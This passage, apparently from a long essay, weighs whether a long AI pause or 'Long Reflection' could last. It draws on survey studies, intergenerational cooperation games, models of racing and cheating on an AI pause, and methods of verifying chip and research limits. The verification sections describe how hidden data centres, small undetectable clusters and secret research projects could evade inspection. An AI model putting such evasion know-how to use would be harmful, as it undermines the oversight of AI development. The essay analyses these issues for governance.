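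It is also easy to say that one cares about the future. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* covers 15 studies in which people, even those who usually care a lot about the future, showed less moral concern for future generations than for living groups they already cared little about. The experiments in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* found that people feel less empathy for someone who will suffer in the future, and that this lowers their donations to a charity that helps future people.

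Prompting can increase people's concern. Donors' empathy recovered somewhat when the experimenters had them imagine the future suffering vividly. Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, reports that short, inexpensive exercises can broaden people's concern for later generations. In the Swedish study, telling people how many descendants they could expect and then having them divide the resources raised support for costly climate policies by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured this modest change within the same survey. A society could repeat such exercises indefinitely, as religions repeat festivals, but nobody has tested what effect that would have.

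### What people think extinction would cost

The philosophical case for both a pause and a Long Reflection gives enormous weight to the future that humanity could lose. Schubert and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share this view, using a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Nearly all ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the gap was bigger between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Parfit thought the second gap was much bigger, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

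Among the British participants who had given the expected ranking, 23% agreed with him. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as a utopia. An American sample showed the same pattern at slightly lower levels. So most people can see the point, but about half need more than a reminder, and the promise of a wonderful future persuades the most people. Advocates of a Long Reflection cannot honestly promise that, since they propose to wait because they don't yet know what a wonderful future would be.

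In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Those estimates are high, but the median participants said the chance would have to be 30% and 40%, respectively, before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. In another study from the paper, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

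Arguments did not shift that ranking much. The researchers gave some participants a 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size, the reasoning that leads many philosophers to put extinction first. Most of these participants learned the method but gave extinction no more priority than a control group did. Fifteen minutes is very little time to change anyone's priorities, and people did want the world to spend far more on preventing extinction than they thought it was spending. Still, the result is a problem for any proposal that relies on billions of people accepting this reasoning. MacAskill himself concedes, in a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote against him, that an abstract ideal about people we will never meet motivates us less than more visible troubles do.

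This evidence counts much more heavily against the Long Reflection than against a pause. Someone can support a pause because AI might kill them or their children, without caring about people in the year 12000. On Ord's plan, the Long Reflection starts after the danger has largely passed, so that fear should have largely faded too. The remaining risk is choosing a worse future than we could have had, and most of Schubert's participants overlooked that kind of loss until someone pointed it out.

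### A game with generations

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used real money, rather than a survey, to test whether people would limit what they take for the sake of later generations. In its intergenerational goods game, five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take up to 20. If together they take no more than 50, the pool refills and passes to five new players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow, so the expected total is 250 units if every generation takes 50, compared with 100 if the first generation takes everything. Players gain nothing from their own restraint, and the later players who benefit cannot repay them.

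The researchers started 20 pools. Of the players who decided freely, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a minority of heavy users depleted the pool. Eighteen of the games went on to a second generation, and only four of those had a full pool to hand over. By the fourth generation none was left.

In a second version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Most of the difference from the first version arises because a cooperative majority can control the median. If 68% of people are willing to cooperate and groups are formed at random, a group of five has no greedy members about 15% of the time, but it has a cooperative majority about 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%. Hauser and colleagues think this is because many people will gladly hold back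 if they can be sure that others won't take advantage of them.

For the same reason, the vote had to bind everyone. When it bound only three of the five players and the other two took what they liked, most pools failed. The researchers also used their players' actual decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound all five players, against 1.5% when it bound three.

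Even 84% implies that a little over 1% of pools fail in each generation. At that rate, only about 3 pools in 1,000 would last for all of Stocker's 500 generations.

The collapse without voting seems solid. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, ran a laboratory version with groups of three and €10 for each player. Of 17 games, five reached the second generation, two the third and none the fourth. They note that this is almost exactly what Hauser's team found, and that a direct replication had found it too. That replication was part of a project that re-ran 21 prominent experiments, described in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. Thirteen of the results held up, and the effects were on average about half their original size.

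Many global problems have no central authority to enforce a vote, so Lohse and Waichman tested whether people could manage without one by letting players pay to fine others in their own group. This helped only partly, with 3 of 18 games reaching the last generation. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave players a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves and found that this generally made them more careful with it. This lends some support to Stocker's suggestion that only much longer lives could sustain a long wait.

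Hauser's experiment doesn't show that a majority would vote to give up decades of life. Its players were deciding about fifty cents, could earn at most a dollar, and made only one decision each. They also knew exactly how much they could take without harming anyone, whereas people holding back from superintelligence would keep arguing about where the line was. Restraint weakened as it required players to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by 10 units, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points, even with voting.

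The game does give good evidence for a narrower claim, that most people will make a small sacrifice for strangers who come after them if a rule binds everyone, but that their good intentions achieve very little without one. Confidence in other people matters too. Respondents to the American survey guessed that their fellow citizens' moral concern ran out after 21 generations, seven fewer than the true average. People who restrain themselves only when they expect others to do so may therefore be giving up too early.

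### Used to waiting

After a few generations, a ban might not feel like a sacrifice. People tend to prefer things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias, and they usually mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain. Someone who grew up without superintelligence, and never expected it, would have nothing to give up. Several people in the online debate made this point against the critics. Residents fight new housing, some political parties exist to slow or reverse change, and our ancestors' tools barely changed for tens of thousands of years at a stretch.

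The example of prehistoric hunter-gatherers shows that humans can live contentedly with very little change, but it is not evidence that they can keep turning down something they know they could have. No one had thought of the alternatives, so hunter-gatherers were not refusing anything. In a Long Reflection, everybody would know roughly what the alternatives were, and companies or rebels might keep reminding them.

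Opposition to housing is a better example, because the opponents know what they are preventing. It also suggests that timing matters a lot. Status quo bias makes people more likely to accept a ban before a technology spreads than after they are used to it. Nobody today lives far past 120, so a limit at that age would take nothing from anyone when it became law. But people who grew old under it would feel a real loss. Growing up with the rule might not make that loss much easier to accept, since people have always grown up knowing they will die and still spend heavily to delay it.

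The habit argument is stronger for superintelligence and star travel. Hanson thought that people might come to see a static world as proper and never leave it. Stocker argues that a Long Reflection would break down, but he ends his essay by wondering why anyone who had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy would ever want to stop. A society cannot both abandon the reflection early and stay in it forever. If people settle into waiting as easily as Hanson fears, Stocker's 500 generations would not need extraordinary concern for posterity to keep waiting. They could follow the rule out of habit, much as people now obey laws and customs without thinking about the distant future.

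### Everyone, or only those who could break it?

A ban on superintelligence or interstellar flight would place different demands on two groups, though Stocker writes of whole generations sacrificing themselves. Most people would have to go without benefits they had never had and keep supporting the law, while the few able to build the banned technology would have to choose not to.

We can learn a lot about the first group from the surveys, but almost nothing about the second. Averages are of little use when one person can break the ban. Suppose a thousand people each had the means to break it, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The ban would then have about a 10% chance of failing every year, and would more likely than not fail within seven years. With only ten such people, it would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years.

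The people able to build a dangerous technology are unlikely to be typical. They will often be the ones who most wanted to build it, and Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence among the private reasons someone might have for hurrying. Rivalry between companies and between states adds to the pressure. But these people need staff, money, electricity and a government's tolerance, all of which depend on the wider public, so even mild public support for a ban could make it very difficult to break.

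The number of people who could break a ban depends on the technology. Building superintelligence currently takes enormous data centres, and building a starship would take much of an economy's output. A treatment for ageing might need only a clinic, and every patient over 100 would have a reason to look for one.

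## Can rivals be kept from breaking it?

A government or company might break a shared restraint simply because it fears that a rival will do so first, even if it has little desire for what is forbidden. Stocker thinks this fear would destroy a Long Reflection. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain enough, a selfish group would do better to go than to wait. He compares this to the Allies' decision to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which put humanity in danger but may still have been rational for them because it denied the weapons to the Axis powers.

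Stocker argues that fear of a breach makes a breach more likely. The more likely it is that someone will break the restraint, the less anyone can expect to gain by waiting for the reflection to finish, and the more reason everyone has to break it first. He concludes that if people knew it was selfishly rational to break the restraint, they would also know that the reflection had zero chance of being completed.

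### When waiting is rational

A small model shows where this reasoning holds and where it fails. Suppose a government values a completed reflection at *W*, being the first to break the restraint at *F*, and seeing someone else break it at *L*. Let *P* be the chance that nobody else breaks it. Waiting is then worth *PW* + (1 − *P*)*L* on average, and breaking is worth *F*, so the government should wait if

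*P* ≥ (*F* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

With *W* = 100, *F* = 80 and *L* = 20, *P* has to be at least 0.75 for waiting to make sense. A government that is 90% sure its rivals will wait can expect 92 from waiting, so it should wait. If it is only 60% sure, it can expect 68 from waiting and should take the 80 instead.

This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back only if it is confident enough that the others will too. It has two stable outcomes. If all the parties expect each other to wait, they all wait, and each gets 100 instead of the 80 it would get by rushing. If they all expect a breach, they all rush, because each prefers 80 to the 20 it would get by waiting. Stocker accurately describes what happens when confidence is below the threshold for holding back. Above that threshold, the same feedback supports restraint, because each year without a breach can make the parties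 more confident in one another.

The threshold is very hard to meet over long periods, though. For a government with ten rivals to be 75% confident that none will break the restraint in 100 years, each rival's annual chance of breaking it can be no more than about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,500. Over 10,000 years, the limit falls to about 0.0003%. It is hard to imagine what evidence could make anyone that sure a foreign government will keep to the restraint.

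If the wait has a known end, the condition gets easier to meet as time passes. Halfway through a century-long wait, each rival's yearly chance of breaking it can be twice as high as at the start. But nobody knows when a Long Reflection would end, so its members could not rely on this.

The result also depends on what the parties want. If the winner would share its gains, raising *L* from 20 to 60, the required confidence falls to 50%. If *F* is greater than *W*, waiting is never rational, however trustworthy everyone else is. This could be true of an actor that wants to rule the galaxy more than it wants the galaxy used well. It could also be true of an impatient actor, since even a 1% annual discount rate makes a *W* of 100 that is a century away worth far less than an immediate 80.

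One such actor can end the restraint even if all the others would prefer to keep it. With the original numbers, if the others think there is more than a 25% chance that someone will break it no matter what they do, each of them should break it first, even if no such actor exists.

The model simplifies by assuming that each actor knows the payoffs and cares only about the average result, that the rivals' decisions are independent, and that their chance of breaking the restraint stays the same from year to year. It also assumes that whoever breaks the restraint first is certain to succeed, and that nobody can see a breach coming or stop it. The last two assumptions favour Stocker, and people can do something about both.

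### A prize that ends the game

Rivals often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two countries share a fishery. Each earns 3 a year if both respect the quota, 5 in a year when it alone cheats, and 1 a year once both have given up on the quota. A country that cheats gains 2 this year and then loses 2 in every later year. If there is at least a 50% chance each year that the fishery will last another year, respecting the quota earns at least as much on average as cheating, even without a court or world government to enforce it.

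Superintelligence might remove this support, because an owner who gained lasting power over everyone else would have no later punishment to fear. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for two countries that have agreed to pause AI. If one secretly advances and the other fails to catch it in time, the result is final, and there is no later round in which to retaliate. Gan also cites earlier work by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who showed that even perfectly informed rivals may choose to fight when an advantage won today would continue to benefit the winner later.

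But nobody reaches such a prize in one step. A developer has to obtain chips, find electricity for them and train a series of models, and rivals can respond at each stage, perhaps violently. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argues that if the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to attack first. He says people who recommend winning the race often forget to ask what the other side would do if it saw that it was about to lose. If he is right, *F* is lower than an optimistic racer thinks. Repeated dealing can therefore still protect a pause, if rivals notice a breach while they have time to act.

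### What the racers would win

The value of breaking a pause first also depends on how carefully people build AI when they are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

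Races also differ in enmity, which is how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model then solves for an equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own.

When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster in equilibrium is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The number of teams is *n*, their enmity is *e*, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

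| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, more information usually does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety, whereas teams with no information choose a moderate level of safety. At low enmity, however, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the last two rows show. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

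No team in this model can agree to stop, so we can't use it to determine whether a pause would hold, but it suggests that breaking one may be worth less than it seems. Suppose the race that follows has a 50% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. In the earlier example, *F* then falls from 80 to 40 and *L* from 20 to 10, and the confidence needed for waiting drops from 75% to 33%. People who believe the technology is dangerous therefore need less trust in each other to keep a pause, while a party that thinks it could build superintelligence safely is harder to keep in one.

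The result about information complicates inspection, because inspectors may reveal how far each side has got while checking that it has stopped. Gan mentions a related argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

### How much watching is enough?

Gan starts from a harder case than the assurance game, because each country would most like to advance in secret while the other waits. In the main example, doing so is worth 3.2 to a country, compared with 2.5 if both wait, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other does, so both race.

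Monitoring changes this because a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of catching the cheat in time is at least about 32%, cheating is no better than complying. Both countries waiting then becomes a stable outcome, though both racing is still stable too, which makes the situation an assurance game.

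A 32% chance of detection means that 68% of secret advances would succeed. The risk of being caught may deter a government that makes the same calculation as Gan, but it is poor protection against one that is reckless or expects to be luckier.

The time available for a response also shrinks as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, though neither country is supposed to use it to improve AI. A secret programme that began two years into the pause would therefore catch up in under six months. Inspectors would have to find it faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring would cost each country more than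 it gained from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and the two countries would never reach a workable agreement at the original monitoring cost.

The dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and treats a cheat as having won once it overtakes the paused leader. In the same example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. But Gan seems right that a pause that stops training but lets chips pile up makes cheating easier every month. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window open. Ord suggests going further up the supply chain and restricting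 the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.

In Gan's model, danger can also weaken restraint. If an open race had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Some safety research during the pause makes the threat credible again, after about six months in the example. Until then, the parties would need another penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage.

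### From bombers to chips

Ord thinks people put far too little thought into verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) before they give up on it. His favourite example is the US-Soviet agreement to reduce nuclear bombers. As he tells it, someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and dragging the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them.

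Starting in 1993, crews in Arizona dropped a 13,000-pound steel blade from a crane to chop 365 B-52s into five pieces each, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*. They left the pieces in place for three months so that Russian satellites could confirm the destruction, and the aircraft were then scrapped. WFSU's *Once A Mighty Bomber, A B-52 Meets Its End In The Desert* (2013) describes a later crew using a circular saw on the last B-52 that the New START treaty required the Air Force to destroy. The crew set the tail at an angle, at least six feet from the fuselage, so that satellites could see it, according to the caption of a U.S. Air Force photograph, *The final elimination of a B-52G* (2013).

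Ord proposes that rivals could destroy AI chips in the same like-for-like way. Matched cuts would leave neither side further behind and would slow the start of any later race. But bombers are large enough to count from space and chips are not, so someone who watches a rival crush 100,000 chips still doesn't know how many are left.

The parties would therefore have to know where the chips are. Ord mentions chips that find their own position by GPS. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains why he and his colleagues prefer to measure how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Of the five kinds of location check they studied, they found that only this one and sending an inspector were secure and accurate enough. Timing the signal was at least as cost-effective as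 sending an inspector in all of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, though it also has serious limitations. The team was studying American export controls, which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. By one estimate, they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association opposed a bill that would require location checks, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors says that representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, told him, though not in writing, that they could do it.

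Knowing a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a data centre's operator could declare the work done there and have trusted computers repeat a sample of it. Power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limiting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. A group could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires moving little data, but it could not be efficiently combined with thousands of other chips to train a new model.

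Most such methods need years of development, but inspectors with cameras could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. As a fallback, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors to check that they stay off. This is the nearest equivalent to a dismantled bomber, though it is easier to undo. It would also deprive people of the AI services those chips provide, so keeping the treaty would mean giving up much more.

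### Chips that nobody has declared

These methods all apply to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that verification would fail first with hidden chips. They think inspectors could control declared data centres, by cutting the power in the worst case. New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and another, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

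Existing chips are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI could identify owners for 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Training a leading model takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How easily inspectors could find a secret data centre depends mostly on its size, which Koopmanschap and Barten measure in H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick:

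| Size in H100s | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building; satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre shipping container |

These prospects assume that nobody is trying to hide. The figure of 10,000 rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a determined state might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to hide. At that scale, informants might be more useful than satellites, since such a site needs builders, engineers and a lot of electricity.

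Detection is good enough to support a pause for now. A rival with one hidden site of 20,000 chips would run a considerable risk of discovery, and in Gan's example a 32% chance is enough. But the same number of chips will do more each year.

### Keeping ideas from improving

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slow end of that range 10,000 would be enough in about two years, and 100 in a little over six. At the fast end, 10,000 would be enough in under seven months, and 100 in less than two years. Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips.

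This change would also be the hardest to reverse. States that refuse inspections can later accept them, and with enough effort they can collect chips that have spread too widely, but they can't make everyone forget a better training method. Finished models would also be hard to eliminate. The largest freely available ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody could prove to a rival that they had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

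Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, automated review of companies' code and sting operations. Verification is easier because few people can do frontier AI research. Scher's rough estimate is tens of thousands worldwide, so a government would struggle to recruit many of the best into a secret project unnoticed. He also expects that making the research illegal would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

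Small experiments would still escape detection. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100s, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. The group would be harder to find if AI systems could do the research themselves, because it would no longer need to recruit scarce experts, who might talk. It could get by with hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research.

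### A halt without end

Even under a ban on AI research, progress in other fields could unintentionally make superintelligence easier to build. Chips for games and phones might keep improving, as might mathematics and neuroscience. For this reason, some people who would welcome a moratorium of years or decades oppose a permanent one. They think it could be maintained only by halting science in general or by having some authority watch every computer and everyone who might misuse one. They regard either outcome as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved.

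Even steady progress would make enforcement much harder. If ten groups could build superintelligence today and the number doubled every decade, more than 10,000 could do so in a century. To keep the yearly chance of a breach constant, enforcers would have to cut each group's chance of trying and succeeding to about a thousandth of its starting level.

Defenders of a long moratorium reply that protective technology can advance too. The ban can hold if the tools for preventing superintelligence improve faster than the tools for building it. People would then need to slow only the science that helps builders most. Defenders also deny that a good future requires exploring every possible technology.

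This is a reasonable answer, but much depends on what the protective technology does. Better detection is a form of surveillance, and Scher warns that governments could use some of his 28 methods for political repression. Engineers can make detection less intrusive. For example, a program could read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, without showing the code to a human inspector. People would still have to write the rules and act on the reports.

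Defences that make a breach less harmful would avoid this problem. Vaccines and better ventilation would limit the damage from an engineered virus, whoever released it, so governments would have less need to monitor laboratories. It isn't clear what would offer similar protection against a superintelligence. The reply is therefore more convincing for biology, where the means of attack are easier to hide, than for superintelligence, which is what most advocates of a moratorium want to stop.

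Ord's alternative is to make fewer people want to break the ban. He observes that hardly anyone tries to clone humans, even though not every laboratory is inspected, because researchers have come to think it wrong. If AI researchers felt the same about building superintelligence, the authorities could achieve the same level of safety with less monitoring. Such a norm would mainly restrain individuals and companies, but a government convinced that its enemy was cheating might ignore it and claim self-defence.

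Stocker believes that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from breaking a Long Reflection. That seems too pessimistic about the next few years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the size that satellites can detect. Inspectors could visit all of them without troubling anybody else. If a hundredth of that power became enough to break the Long Reflection, inspectors would have 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres to check, and would have to look for hidden ones among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity. If a home computer became enough, they would have to monitor people's homes.

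## How long do institutions and agreements last?

Inspections work only as long as somebody employs the inspectors. A restraint lasting centuries would therefore need treaties, agencies and governments that last equally long, or successors that take over in time. Records of how long institutions and agreements have survived give a rough idea of how difficult that would be.

The hazard rate is the chance that something that still exists will end within the next year. If that chance is always *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a large group to end. A half-life of *T* years corresponds to a hazard rate of 1 − 0.5<sup>1/*T*</sup>, which is about 0.69 divided by *T*.

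| Half-life | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 years (national constitutions) | 3.6% | 2.6% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 200 years (premodern states) | 0.35% | 71% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

An institution needs a yearly risk of ending about fifty times lower than a typical constitution's to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about five hundred times lower to have an even chance of lasting 10,000. These figures assume that the risk is the same at every age. In practice it changes with age, and differently for constitutions and states.

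### National constitutions

People write constitutions partly to bind their successors, which makes them a natural comparison for a long restraint. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every constitution that any independent state except the United Kingdom had adopted since 1789. They found 792, of which governments had replaced or suspended 600 by 2006. They used survival analysis, a statistical method that takes account of how long the other 192 have lasted so far, even though their final lifespans are unknown.

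An early draft of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) estimated that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18 and that 19% survive to age 50. *Conclusion* (2012), by the same authors, gives the median lifespan as nineteen years, which is also the age at which Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions should expire. Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, and he would presumably have objected to a Long Reflection on the same grounds.

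A constitution's risk of ending changes with its age. A passage from the book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives a peak risk of about 2.7% a year at age fifteen, falling to 2% by age fifty. These numbers don't quite match the other figures, because about 60% of constitutions would reach nineteen if the risk never exceeded 2.7%. But the discrepancy hardly matters over long periods. If 19% of constitutions reach fifty and 2% of those remaining end each year after that, about 7% reach 100 and one in a billion reaches 1,000.

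Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. Such a leader can accept the limit, amend the text, get a court to reinterpret it, or discard the whole document. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. A restraint on superintelligence would face the same threat from any leader who wanted what it prohibited. Wars, coups and other crises increase the threat, though over half of constitutions survive even major shocks.

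A constitution's age is only a rough guide to how long its rules last. Across 92 features, the correlation between a constitution and its replacement was 0.53, so new constitutions tend to keep much of the old ones' content. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, mostly under authoritarian governments that differed little. In Chile, by contrast, General Pinochet's 1980 constitution remained in force, with large amendments, after his dictatorship ended.

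### International organisations

A treaty on superintelligence would probably need an international organisation to run it. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ended. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, if another replaced or absorbed it, or if it had done nothing for more than ten years.

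The 218 organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. A typical organisation lives longer than that, because this average leaves out the 343 that were still going. For a short agreement, the first ten years are more informative, since every organisation had been founded at least ten years before the data ends. Only 47 of the 561 ended within ten years, so about 92% survived. This is somewhat encouraging for a ten-year pause, but few of those organisations were trying to stop their members from doing something as tempting as building superintelligence.

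Some organisations last much longer than constitutions. Of the 24 organisations that states founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. This implies an average risk of closing of not much more than 0.7% a year, or a half-life of about a century. At that rate, about 12% would last 300 years and roughly one in 900 would last 1,000. However, these estimates are based on only 24 organisations, none of them much over two centuries old.

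The long-lived organisations, such as the International Telecommunication Union (1865), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (1875), also had unusually uncontroversial jobs. Every country benefits when letters cross borders and a kilogram weighs the same everywhere, and hardly anyone gains from disrupting these arrangements. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni modelled only endings without a successor or a merger, she estimated that security organisations had about 1.8 times the yearly risk of economic ones, and technical organisations about half the risk of economic ones. By 1929, the First World War and its aftermath had ended both of the security organisations that existed in 1914, but only 2 of the 19 technical ones.

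An agency that enforced a moratorium would do technical work, such as counting chips and reading power meters, but its purpose would be security. Its members would argue over it as they argue over weapons. Its chances of lasting would probably be closer to an alliance's than to the Universal Postal Union's.

Wide membership may help organisations last. At any given time, European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, perhaps because a crisis in one region leaves a global body with plenty of members who still need it. But much of this gap comes from regional organisations that merged or handed their work to a successor. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted those as survivors, the differences between regional and global bodies were no longer statistically significant. Organisations with more members were still less likely to end, though this may be because successful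 organisations attract more members.

Major international organisations also die less often than minor ones. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) classed organisations as major if they had many members, strong institutions or a large staff. By their own coding of the records, 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones and 26% overall. The League of Nations was one of the 21 major organisations that died. Its members decided that replacing it with the United Nations was worthwhile despite the considerable drawbacks.

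An organisation's survival can be a poor measure of its success. The League existed in law until 1946, years after it had stopped restraining anyone. Dijkstra and Debre cite a study by Julia Gray which found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead, or were "zombies" that carried on without making progress towards their goals. A moratorium could likewise remain formally in place for a very long time without restraining anyone.

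### Premodern states

The governments that sign a treaty will not last forever either. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis and found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) says the researchers analysed 324 states and found similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China. Because the risk stops rising, a few states can last far longer than the rest, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives much past 100.

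States typically lasted about 200 years, according to *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*. If half of states survived 200 years and their risk of ending stayed constant, a state would have a 3% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The real chance is probably lower, because states face a higher risk after their first two centuries.

It is often hard to say when a state ended. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) points out that the endings in the data range from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population. The end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1204, when Crusaders partitioned it, or to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople. The researchers therefore used ranges of dates, and they got similar results with a second database of 291 societies. But an earlier study of 42 empires had found no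 ageing. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) describes plans to expand and improve the data. The proposed explanations for ageing, including growing inequality and environmental damage, are still conjectures.

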